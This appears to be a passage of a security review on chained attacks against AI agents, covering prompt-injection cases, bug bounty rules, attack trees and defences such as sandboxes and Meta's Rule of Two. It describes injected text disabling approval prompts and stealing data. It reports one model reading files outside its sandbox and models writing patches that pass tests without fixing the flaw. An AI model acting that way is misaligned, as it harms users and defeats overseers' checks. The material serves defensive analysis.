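| Rogue Agent | Permission to edit one chatbot | Configuration, tools, interface | No | Talked to another chatbot | Conversations | None known | Google |
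| AgentForger | A link | All four | No | Clicked the link | Mail, chats and files | None known | OpenAI |
| KnotScryer's two email skills | An email | Tools | Yes, indirect | Asked the agent to handle the mail | Contract details | Test only | The user or the agent's maker |

### What went wrong repeatedly

In many of these chains, a component accepted evidence of one thing as proof of another. ServiceNow treated an email address as proof of who had written a message, and Claude's extension treated a web origin as proof of who had made a request. Cline's nightly workflow relied on a cache key in the same way. The lookups worked as designed, but a more powerful component mistakenly relied on the result without making its own check.

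Both language models and ordinary software also treated data as instructions. The old CAPTCHA turned a message into a script, and VS Code applied a setting that Copilot had written. A model can mistake any text it reads for instructions, while an editor does so only at particular places, such as a settings file or a start-up hook, where a programmer can add a check.

Approval often failed because the attacker could give it or turn it off. In ClaudeBleed, the Dispatch attack and BodySnatcher, the attacker answered the approval prompt in the user's place. In the GitHub Copilot and AgentForger attacks, the injected or forged request turned approval off. Telling users to read approval prompts carefully would have done little in any of these cases, because the attacks didn't need the user's answer.

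### When the model's judgement mattered

Six of the thirteen attacks needed no prompt injection. In Rogue Agent, the attacker's code bypassed the model. In the other five, the model received a request that seemed to come from its user. It could still find the request odd, as Claude did when Weizman's script asked for an unfamiliar package, but it could not reliably tell an impostor from a user with an unusual request.

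Refusal made a clear difference in Preamble's test, where Claude never ran the planted commands. Refusal protects best when it is difficult for the attacker to try again, for example because each attempt requires luring an employee to a particular page.

The attacks also differ in who could have started them. Anyone with an employee's email address could have carried out EchoLeak, whereas Rogue Agent required permission to edit a company's chatbot. Vendors weigh this difference heavily when deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability.

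### How severity scores treat a chain

CVSS, the scoring system that Manifold used, rates one vulnerability at a time. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, the US non-profit that owns the system, has a section on attacks that chain several vulnerabilities together. The section contains guidance for analysts and adds no component to the score.

If exploiting one flaw gives an attacker what they need to exploit another, the analyst may score the flaws together, using the least restrictive conditions for exploitation and the greatest harm. The analyst should also list each flaw separately with its own score.

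The guide to the previous version, FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), has an example with two flaws. Flaw A gives full control of a computer, but only to someone who already has an ordinary account there. Flaw B lets a stranger run code over the internet with limited effect, provided that a user takes some action. The version 3.1 formula gives these scores:

| | Conditions for exploitation | Harm | Score |
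| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw A | An account on the computer | High | 7.8 |
| Flaw B | None, but a user must act | Low | 6.3 |
| B followed by A | As for B | As for A | 8.8 |

The chain scores higher than either flaw alone because B removes the condition that made A hard to exploit. ShadowPrompt has the same structure. The attack on the extension required a foothold on a claude.ai subdomain, and the CAPTCHA flaw gave any website that foothold.

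A CVSS score does not measure how often a model obeys an injected instruction, so an attack that works once in 50 attempts can receive the same score as one that works every time. FIRST also advises analysts to assume any reasonable configuration that the attack needs. That advice supports Manifold's score of 9.6 for fake clicks when Claude acts without asking, but the score does not reflect how many people use that mode. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes only base scores, which do not account for current attacks or a particular company's circumstances.

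### Why a chain may have no CVE

A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a particular product, and many large vendors assign the numbers for their own products. If a vendor considers every step in an attack chain to be intended behaviour, it has no reason to assign a number. Security software that looks for known CVEs will then not warn customers about the chain.

Reports by LayerX and Koi about Claude Desktop's extensions had different outcomes. LayerX gave its calendar attack the maximum score of 10, but the attack has no CVE, according to BeyondMachines' *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerability Exposes Users to Zero-Click RCE*. TechRepublic's *10K Claude Desktop Users Exposed by Zero-Click Vulnerability* describes the attack as a "workflow failure", in which Claude chooses connectors and combines them unsafely. Koi had earlier reported flaws in three of Anthropic's own extensions, for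 Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Anthropic's reporting programme verified those flaws as high severity, with a score of 8.9, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*. The flaws Koi found were in the code of particular extensions, whereas LayerX's attack resulted from Claude connecting extensions that each worked as intended.

### What bug bounty rules exclude

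Bug bounty programmes pay outside researchers to report flaws, and their rules show which problems a vendor considers its own. Anthropic's rules of May 2026 exclude account takeovers, physical compromise, insiders and social engineering, subject to Anthropic's discretion. Read strictly, they exclude Pentera's attack on two grounds, because it starts with a hijacked account and may use a false error message to persuade the owner to install a tool. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* had the same exclusions in December 2025, but Anthropic's reply to Pentera instead said that the features were working as intended.

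Anthropic accepts a report of several vulnerabilities if the researcher needs them all to demonstrate the impact. But under its rules, the user is responsible for some chains, such as when the user lets Claude Code edit files without asking and another program then runs one of those files. Microsoft fixed a similar weakness in GitHub Copilot, which wrote files without approval by default, so the user had not chosen to allow it.

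The February 2025 version of Google's general rules reduces the reward by a fixed step when an attacker needs prior access to something belonging to the victim, for example from $5,000 to $3,133.70. The panel may reconsider the amount if the researcher later demonstrates a chain. But Google's *Attacks working only when sharing local account with the attacker* treats a report as invalid if the attacker must share the victim's login on a computer, since anyone using that login can already open the browser's files.

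Google also has a category that would fit many of the chains built from intended features. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an "abuse risk" as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. The feature can stay, but it needs protections. SecurityWeek reports that Google's reward programme for AI products excludes prompt injections, because Google considers such a programme the wrong way to handle problems with content. The programme does cover attacks that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive data, so a researcher who reports an injection has to show that it leads to one of these results.

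In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a programme for safety problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. It explicitly covers prompt injection, in which an outsider's text hijacks an agent. The announcement does not mention prior compromise of an account or device. The attack must work at least half the time, presumably so that staff can reproduce it. That threshold excludes some attacks that would worry a victim. If an injection works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

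Microsoft assigned CVEs to EchoLeak, CoSnitch and the GitHub Copilot flaw, none of which required the attacker to control the victim's account beforehand. It also fixed the flaw in Edge that Forever Security exploited with a malicious extension, and Google fixed the similar one in Chrome. Both companies therefore treated the problem as a vulnerability even though the attacker needed prior access through the extension.

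### Rewards, fixes and responsibility

Researchers complain most when a vendor decides what to fix by what its bug bounty programme covers. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative reported a way to escape the sandbox of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using a malicious code repository. According to the timeline in *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026), OpenAI reproduced the behaviour but rejected the report as outside its bounty programme. The researchers replied that they wanted no reward and asked for a fix date. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default Codex product, and the researchers published it with no patch available.

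A similar dispute concerned a cloud service unrelated to AI. The Register's *"Nice catch" then denied bug bounty for flaw it still hasn't fixed* reports that Google refused a reward, saying the attacker would first need a highly privileged account. The researcher, O'Leary, also said Microsoft had rejected one of his reports and then quietly patched the flaw without a CVE.

Vendors have practical reasons for narrow rules. Every report takes staff time, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty in October after a surge of invalid automated reports. Excluding phishing and account takeovers also discourages researchers from attacking real employees and customers. But the same rule can exclude an attack in which the assistant itself misleads its user.

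Vendors are more likely to act when an attack crosses a security boundary they have promised to maintain. Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues in Antigravity, its coding tool, which made them ineligible for rewards. Willison quotes a researcher who said Google had called his finding "intended behavior". In *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger complained that he had reported some of the same flaws months earlier in Windsurf, which Google based Antigravity on. But when Pillar Security got past Antigravity's Secure Mode, which Google offered as protection, Google patched the flaw and paid a reward, according to CyberScoop.

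If an attack requires prior access, that is a good reason to reduce the reward for reporting it, but the flaw should be left unfixed on those grounds only if the attack adds little to what the attacker already had. By that test, the case for a fix was much stronger for Pentera's report than for Preamble's.

The vendor is usually in the best position to break a chain. In Pentera's case, an employer could restrict extensions, but only Anthropic could make the app require approval before accepting a new preference. When two people write skills separately, they may not know about each other's work, so the maker of the agent that runs both skills has the best chance of warning the user. Users who turn off approval also bear some responsibility, as long as the product has made clear what protection they are giving up.

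### Evidence of criminal use

In a widely repeated finding, Google reported that detections of malicious prompt injection rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Its researchers searched for typical injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive with 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. They had Gemini classify the results, then checked those by hand. Google's post gives no absolute number, so the rise could be from a very small base.

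Most of the injections that Google found were pranks, attempts to promote a website, or requests for AI systems to stay away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were crude and often looked like experiments. Google did not find significant numbers of the advanced attacks that security researchers had published. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases will miss unusual ones.

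Some news coverage overstated this evidence. AI News (2026) wrote that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google had counted instructions on pages and did not report that any agent had obeyed them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* was more careful, noting that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

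Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, gives better evidence of criminal intent. It describes 12 cases from live websites. One page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and contained 24 injection attempts, meant to make an AI system approve the scam as a legitimate advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad-checking system. Another page was meant to make an agent send $5,000 to the attacker's account. Across Unit 42's detections, the most common aim was to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 rated severity by what the attacker wanted, so a "critical" rating does not mean anyone lost data. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against these attacks.

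*Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a steeper rise, citing Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July. Detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of the prompts that Check Point observed. These figures also count detections rather than successful attacks, and a vendor's count can rise when its customers or detection methods change.

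Criminals now aim injections at business inboxes, as in the invoice emails that Sublime Security found in October, but again there is no evidence that an agent complied. The Cline release is the strongest known case of an injection leading to real consequences, and even there the link between the injection and the stolen token is inferred. There is much better evidence that real attackers use coding assistants without injection, as with Mini Shai-Hulud's start-up hooks and the malware that used victims' own assistants to search for data.

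Successful injections may also be hard to detect. A victim of an attack like EchoLeak would see only an ordinary answer from Copilot. The small number of confirmed victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ransomware, where attackers reveal the attack when they demand a ransom.

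## Mapping attack paths across identity, configuration, tools and interface

A successful attack may leave few traces, so a company that waits for reports of victims could learn of a chain too late. It can instead map the chains that its own assistants make possible, commonly with an attack tree, which has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps that lead to it underneath. Bruce Schneier popularised attack trees in 1999 for ordinary computer security, and they work equally well for agents.

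### Drawing the tree

Mapping an attack path starts with what an attacker would want and what could give them the authority to get it. In Pentera's attack on Claude Desktop, the assets are the files, passwords and open sessions on the owner's computer, along with the account's conversations and connected services. The sources of authority are the Claude login, the saved preferences, the owner's approvals and, in a company, the administrator's list of permitted extensions. The owner's inbox is also a source of authority, because anyone who can read it can sign in to Claude, but it would not be on a list of Claude's own components.

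Next, record what each component accepts from the others, and what it checks first.

| Component | What it accepts | Where that comes from | What it checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's login | A click on an emailed link | Anyone who can read the inbox | That the link is valid |
| Claude Desktop | Saved preferences | The account | Nothing that Pentera reported |
| The model | Instructions in the preferences | Claude Desktop | Whether they look suspicious |
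| The command tool | A command | The model | The owner's approval, if the settings require it |
| The owner | Advice to install a tool | The model | Whether the advice sounds plausible |

Some components are hard to see. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to use a second AI service. That service may also be open to prompt injection, and its answers return to Claude as tool output.

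The third step is to join the weaknesses with AND, where the attacker needs all of them, and OR, where any one will do. Pentera's attack needs five letters:

- A: the attacker gets into the account.
- S: the altered setting takes effect on the computer.
- M: the model complies.
- T: a command tool is already present.
- U: the owner installs one when Claude asks.

The attacker succeeds if

A AND S AND M AND (T OR U)

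This gives two paths, A-S-M-T and A-S-M-U.

Finally, look for the smallest sets of fixes that block at least one step on every path. A quick way to find them is to swap every AND with OR and every OR with AND:

A OR S OR M OR (T AND U)

Blocking A, S or M is enough by itself. T and U have to be blocked together, because the owner can still install the tool if only T is blocked.

Adding an attack path changes which fixes are enough. Weizman's attack reached Claude Desktop through a malicious browser extension (E) and the Dispatch feature (D), without stealing a login or changing a preference. With "OR (E AND D AND M)" added to the tree, perfect login security no longer protects the computer. A model that always refused would block both routes, but no developer can promise one, so it is safer to treat better training as lowering the odds that an attack succeeds. If M doesn't count as a fix,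 every smallest set needs a fix for each route, such as confirming preference changes on the device and turning Dispatch off.

A larger set of fixes can be easier to carry out than a smaller one. Blocking T and U takes two changes, but an employer can make both by removing command tools and leaving them off the list of permitted extensions, while only Anthropic can add a confirmation for S. Each attacker's goal also needs its own tree. A thief who just wants to read old conversations needs only A, so none of the other fixes would help.

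A person can find the sets by hand in a tree this small. For large trees, finding the smallest set is the hitting set problem, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. No known method solves every large case quickly, though software often handles practical ones well.

### A worked example with invented figures

Nobody has published success rates for Pentera's attack, so these figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

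| Step | Invented figure |
| --- | --- |
| A thief gets into the owner's account within a year | 0.02 |
| The altered setting takes effect | 1 |
| The model complies | 0.5 |
| A command tool is already present | 0.3 |
| An owner without the tool installs it when asked | 0.4 |

Steps joined by AND multiply. The OR needs more care, because only the 70% of owners who lack the tool can be talked into installing it. Adding 0.3 and 0.4 would count some owners twice. The yearly chance that an attacker runs commands on a given owner's computer is

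0.02 × 1 × 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.0058

or about 6 in 1,000.

| Change | Yearly chance | Share of the original risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0058 | 100% |
| Remove the tool, but let owners install it | 0.004 | 69% |
| Prevent new installations, but leave existing tools | 0.003 | 52% |
| Add a check that stops nine in ten altered settings | 0.00058 | 10% |
| Remove the tool and prevent installation | 0 | 0% |

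Removing the tool leaves more than two-thirds of the risk, because any owner might now fall for the false error message. The check on settings reduces the risk far more because both paths pass through it. The zero in the last row covers only the paths in this tree. The file-writing route that Oasis Security found would need its own branch.

The account theft rate is probably the hardest figure to estimate, but it doesn't change how the fixes rank. If the true rate were 0.002, every result would be ten times smaller and the order would stay the same. The figures for the tool do affect the ranking, because preventing installation ranks above removing the tool only if fewer owners have the tool than would agree to install it.

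### When the steps are not independent

As with Copilot's safeguards, each figure should assume that the attacker has already got past the earlier steps, because an average over all owners can be badly wrong.

Suppose thieves prefer the accounts of software developers, who are also more likely to have a command tool. The overall theft rate is still 0.02, and 30% of owners still have the tool, but they now account for 75% of the stolen accounts. The result is

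0.02 × 1 × 0.5 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.0085

which is 47% higher, although none of the averages has changed. The fixes also change places. Removing the tool still leaves 0.004, but preventing new installations now leaves 0.0075, so the better of the two fixes has become much the worse.

A check can also share a weakness with an earlier step. Confirmation by email might stop nine in ten thieves who stole a browser session, but almost none who can already read the owner's inbox. Against thieves with inbox access, the risk would stay near 0.0058 instead of falling to the calculated 0.00058.

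Attackers can also retry with different wordings. If the model complies with half of all wordings, and the results are independent, three wordings give the attacker a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of at least one success, which raises the yearly risk to about 0.010. In practice, a model that refuses one wording is probably more likely to refuse the next, so the true figure would be between the single-attempt risk and 0.010.

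The same model also serves every owner. Under the original figures, a company with 1,000 owners would expect about 20 stolen accounts and six compromised computers a year. If the model has an independent 50% chance of complying with the attack for each owner, most years will be fairly close to that. But if the current version complies either for every owner or for none, half of all years will bring no compromised computers and the other half about 12. The average is the same, but a security team prepared for six would be overwhelmed in a year with 12.

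Calculations like these are therefore poor forecasts. They are more useful for comparing fixes, as long as analysts repeat the comparison with different assumptions and distrust any ranking that reverses.

### What the published frameworks add

An attack tree contains only the steps that somebody thought of. Analysts can find more steps in several published frameworks, but these frameworks differ in how well they represent combinations of steps.

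*The Promptware Kill Chain* divides an attack into seven stages: getting text into the model's input, overcoming the model's refusals, exploring what the assistant can reach, persisting, receiving new commands, spreading, and doing the final harm. Some stages depend on others. An attacker can send new commands only if the planted instructions both persist and make the assistant fetch text from the internet. Preventing persistence would stop these commands, but the attacker could still steal data in a single conversation.

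Pentera's attack fits every stage except spreading and, perhaps, overcoming refusals. No incident in the review covered more than five stages, and attackers sent new commands through the model itself in only two. In other cases, the attacker first ran code on the computer and then used ordinary malware.

The framework also matches defences to attack stages. For example, asking the user to confirm helps against both saved memories and the final harm, provided the attacker can't answer the question.

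Its main limitation is that it describes a sequence and can't show alternatives, such as an existing tool and a newly installed one. It begins with the injected text, so the theft of the login comes before its first stage. Rogue Agent doesn't fit at all, because the attacker's code bypassed the model. The stage counts are also rough. The paper gives the number of attacks with four or more stages as 15, 21 and 22 in different places, and it counts an email waiting in a mailbox as persistence. Brodt, Schneier and their co-authors offer the framework as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

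OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a list of ten risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce the categories:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
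8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of human trust
10. Rogue agents

This is a good checklist. Its ninth category, for example, can remind someone drawing the Claude Desktop tree that the owner's trust in Claude is a weakness. But a list can hide how an attack worked. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack, although the attack depended equally on gaps in a link filter and a browser policy. The category closest to a chain is cascading failures, which OWASP describes, according to SC Media, as the amplification of an initial defect into system-wide impact. That describes one fault spreading, but two skills can be dangerous together even when neither has a fault.

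ATLAS is MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It lists tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate goals, and techniques for achieving them. Its case studies record which techniques occurred together. In May, MITRE (2026) reported that a project had added more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies, plus a graph for exploring the catalogue.

ATLAS comes closest to an attack tree in MITRE's (2026) study of OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. The study combines four attacks into one graph. In one of them, clicking a link let an attacker's page change the agent's configuration. The attacker could then turn off user confirmation, leave the sandbox and run commands on the computer. Rehberger's attack on GitHub Copilot also relied on a setting that removed approval. In February 2026, MITRE had no recommended mitigation for the changed configuration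 or the sandbox escape, and listed both as "still under investigation".

The graph helped the team identify the "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on (MITRE, 2026). In a small sample of four attacks from ten days, the most common included prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. It is sensible to prioritise blocking common techniques, but this may not close every path. One of the four attacks began with control panels that owners had left open to the internet, so even a perfect defence against hidden instructions in web pages would not have stopped it.

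*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes MAESTRO. This framework divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model and its data to the wider environment of users and other agents. IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software, says analysts look for threats both within and across layers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, version 2.0 has ten layers, and some, including identity management, span the others. These spanning layers suit the cases here because a stolen login affects settings, tools and approvals at once.

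| Framework | Most useful for | Combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promptware kill chain | Putting the steps of an injection attack in order | Shows a sequence and some dependencies, but no alternative routes |
| OWASP Top 10 | Noticing a kind of weakness that the tree lacks | Mostly a list |
| MITRE ATLAS | Checking whether a step has worked before | Shows them for recorded attacks |
| MAESTRO | Finding weaknesses where parts of a system meet | Prompts a search across layers, but leaves the AND and OR to the analyst |

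Software can find new combinations if someone describes the components precisely enough. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, wrote formal models of five protocols that agents use to communicate. They then ran a model checker, a program that explores every state a finite model can reach, to test the protocols against 11 security principles. When a principle fails, the program outputs the steps that broke it, which amount to an attack path. According to one principle, an agent A may hand another agent B only powers that A itself has:

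delegation[A][B] ⊆ capabilities[A]

Zheng and Zhang then combined protocols in five further models and found 20 violations. In one case, text injected through MCP caused an agent to use A2A, a protocol for delegating work between agents, to pass on more authority than the task allowed. An analyst who examined either protocol alone would not have found this problem. The results are preliminary, and some of the principles are stricter than the protocols' guarantees, so not every violation is a bug. The program also can't find a path through a component missing from the model.

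### Connectors that change after review

A correct map of attack paths can become outdated within weeks. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for connector changes, tracked 2,517 connectors for Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Its *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of them (37%) changed, rarely with any notice or new request for consent. Developers added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already live.

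Dropbox's connector changed in several ways at once.

| | Start of study | End of study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked as destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Permission scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Adds instructions to the model's input | No | Yes |

A company that approved the connector in May had approved something much less powerful than what its employees were using in July.

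The headline figure overstates the problem because many of the changes were minor. They include 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions, some of which may only clarify the wording. Only 21 connectors, fewer than 1%, went from read-only to being able to create, edit or delete content. Another 283 began adding their own instructions to the model's input, largely because ChatGPT had just introduced a field for them.

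Most of those instructions help the agent use the connector, but they also let an outside company put text into the model's input. The Aleph connector included an instruction for agents to submit feedback whenever a tool returned wrong or incomplete results. PromptArmor points out that the feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with.

Even a rare change can be serious if it completes a combination such as the lethal trifecta. Companies should redraw the tree, or recompute the capability closure of the installed tools, whenever a connector gains new instructions, a wider permission or a tool that can write. They should also briefly check any rewritten tool description, because the model uses it to decide when to call the tool.

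### AI models that build exploit chains

Until recently, the work needed to find and combine several flaws helped protect systems from attack. In August 2026, the security company XBOW used AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, to build an attack that runs code on a Windows computer when the user loads a web page in Chrome. The attack combined three previously unknown bugs. The first gave control of memory inside Chrome's JavaScript engine, the second allowed that control to be used for a single write outside the engine's inner sandbox, and the third allowed that write to be used to run code outside Chrome.

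According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), XBOW built the chain in six days with about $40,000 of AI use, and Google paid it $250,000. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who built the chain with the agents, estimates that a team of four would once have needed six to nine months. But the six days followed months of preparation, and XBOW's first Chrome chain took two months. People also chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to join.

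Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains, built with an internal model, against widely used browsers and operating systems. The Chrome chain used four flaws, and the Linux chain ran commands over a network with full control of the system, without a login or any user action. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) notes that Anthropic reports "little human involvement" but doesn't specify what people did at each step.

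These chains exploit conventional bugs, not the design of AI agents, but they still affect an agent's attack tree because the agent runs on the same software. An attacker who can break out of Chrome from a web page doesn't need a malicious extension or a stolen Claude login to reach the computer. An analyst should also be wary of giving a step a low probability because it takes rare skill. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by Claude Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine them into complete attacks.

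When searching for bugs takes little effort, attackers can also find replacements for the ones they lose. XBOW's chain nearly failed when it turned out that Google already knew about one of its bugs, but the researchers had built the chain from interchangeable pieces and swapped in another. In the attack tree, that step had become an OR node, so fixing one bug no longer closed the path.

Patches can help attackers because they show where the flaws were. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, and the model produced eight complete attack chains that gave an ordinary user full control of the system. Companies that install updates slowly therefore have less time than they used to before attackers can exploit the flaws.

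Defenders can run the same searches, and so far they have found many of these flaws first. Google fixed all three bugs that XBOW found, and Anthropic reported its findings to the vendors before publishing. By Chrome 156, Google had fixed 62 serious flaws that Anthropic reported. Companies could also use models to search their own agents for combinations of weaknesses, as KnotScryer's developers did with skills.

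Repair is harder to automate. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex vulnerabilities under various conditions. Both models had a low rate of complete fixes. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable paths through the code, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Newer models may do better, but a defender who relies on a model's patch should retry every path in the tree, including those the original attack didn't use.

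## Designing agents so that one failure does not lead to the next

Vendors can patch only the flaws they know about, and attackers can now find new ones quickly. A designer can also assume that some step in a chain will succeed and limit what the attacker gains from it. The most valuable defences block a step that every path in the attack tree shares. Few do, so an agent needs protection at each layer, and each protection adds expense, slows the agent or makes it less useful.

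### Identity: logins and access keys

A passkey would have kept Pentera's researchers out of the Claude account. A passkey is a secret stored on the user's phone or computer, and the device can prove to a website that it has the secret without sending it. Passkeys resist phishing because each one works only with the real site's address, so a fake login page receives nothing useful. The protection disappears if the service still lets people recover an account by email, but stricter recovery locks out some genuine owners.

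A passkey, like any stronger login, doesn't protect a session that is already open. Tying each session to one device would make copied session data useless elsewhere, and would have confined Preamble's attacker to the computer they had already infected. But the owner would have to sign in separately on every device.

The agent's credentials need limits too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised. A narrow credential covers only what a task needs, such as reading one folder, and a short-lived one expires within minutes or hours. If Cline's npm token had expired after an hour, a thief who stole it in January could have published with it until it expired, but not in February. If the credential for ServiceNow's example agent had excluded the account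 and role tables, Costello could have created other records but not an administrator.

Developers often give agents broad, permanent access because then nobody has to work out what each task needs, and no credential can expire partway through a long task and cause it to fail.

### Configuration: settings that only the owner can change

A change to a synced setting reaches every device, so it should require a fresh login. The login should use a passkey, because an attacker who can read the owner's email would pass an email check. Most people rarely change these settings, so the extra step would take them a few seconds a month.

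Each device could then show the old and new text side by side before applying the change. Pentera's encoded block would have looked strange beside a request for short answers. The owner might still approve a plausible sentence, so this works best against instructions that an attacker has had to disguise. Users also need to see the text of new saved memories, not just a notice that something changed, so they can judge whether they want them.

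An agent should not be able to change the settings that control its own approvals. If GitHub Copilot's approval setting had been in a file outside the project folder that Copilot could not write to, Rehberger's planted instruction could not have turned approval off.

Restricting the agent does not stop malware such as the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, which runs with the developer's permissions and can edit whatever the developer can. Only settings that an administrator controls would resist it. The restriction also means that users can no longer ask the assistant to change a setting for them, and colleagues can no longer share these settings by storing them in a project.

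### Tools: sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* compare sandboxes with other defences using one example, in which an agent reviews a stranger's proposed code change and a comment in the code tells it to upload the user's private key.

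| Defence | Effect on this attack |
| --- | --- |
| Saved copy of the project | None, because restoring files does not bring back a stolen key |
| Approval prompt | Shows the upload command, if the user reads it |
| File sandbox | Stops the agent from reading the key |
| Network sandbox | Stops the agent from uploading it |

Either sandbox would stop the theft even if the model obeyed the comment and the user approved the command. But the agent needs access to some files and often some websites, and an attacker can try to exploit each exception. EchoLeak, for example, sent data out through an approved Microsoft domain that fetched other addresses on request.

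A sandbox may also have exits that its designers overlooked. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code had a hidden path to the public internet. An attacker could use this path to leak the user's messages and uploaded files with a single malicious prompt. The agent itself may also find a gap. In external testing, Claude Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

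Files can carry an attack out of a sandbox without any network connection, as in Khan's attack through Cline's cache. A designer therefore has to check which other programs read what the sandboxed agent writes.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple test for dangerous combinations. It says that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

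- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers harmful changes that send nothing out, such as deleting invoices.

Meta's example is an email assistant much like the bookkeeper's, which has all three properties. Without A, it would read only messages from trusted senders and so miss those from new customers. Without B, it would have no access to the real inbox and would be useful only for testing. Without C, it could send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person had checked the draft. This last option would disrupt the bookkeeper's work least, since most of it involves sorting and filing.

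Meta says an agent that needs all three properties should act only with human approval or another reliable check. Such an agent can also switch between pairs of the properties during a session. For example, it could research a question on the open web and then permanently lose its outside connection before opening company files. Instructions from a web page might still mislead it, but it could no longer send the files out.

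The rule depends on someone classifying the agent correctly. A reviewer might have decided that Cline's triage workflow lacked B, because its route to the publishing tokens ran through the shared cache. The rule also depends on the system identifying its users correctly. ServiceNow's agent took its instructions from an administrator, which looks like trusted input, but an outsider could pose as an administrator.

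Meta says the rule supplements ordinary precautions, such as giving each program as little access as possible. It also warns that an agent with only two properties can still give the user false information, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

### Checking a whole set of tools: DSCC

Schneider and colleagues automated a stricter kind of check in their Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC). It requires every tool to have a written policy that states, among other things, how sensitive the tool's data can be (on a scale of Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted) and whether the tool sends data outside the organisation.

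Before a session starts, DSCC merges the policies of all the tools the agent has requested, always keeping the strictest value. The session's sensitivity level is

C = max(C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ)

where C₀ is the level of the starting data and the others are the levels of the n tools. A Public tool and a Confidential tool together make a Confidential session. If a session is Confidential or higher and includes a tool that sends data out, DSCC refuses to start it. Adding a tool can never loosen the merged policy.

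In the default "clearance" mode, every tool must also have clearance for the session's level. The alternative "taint" mode lets a tool with lower clearance handle sensitive data, but the data keeps its label and still cannot leave. Schneider and colleagues applied both modes to a catalogue of 32 tools with 16 policies.

| Combinations checked | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
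| Pairs of policies | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Groups of three policies | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of tools | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Groups of three tools | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These figures measure how strict the system is, not how many attacks it stops. They also depend on how the researchers labelled the tools. In clearance mode, the system blocked 95 pairs of policies, 91 of them simply because the two policies had different sensitivity levels.

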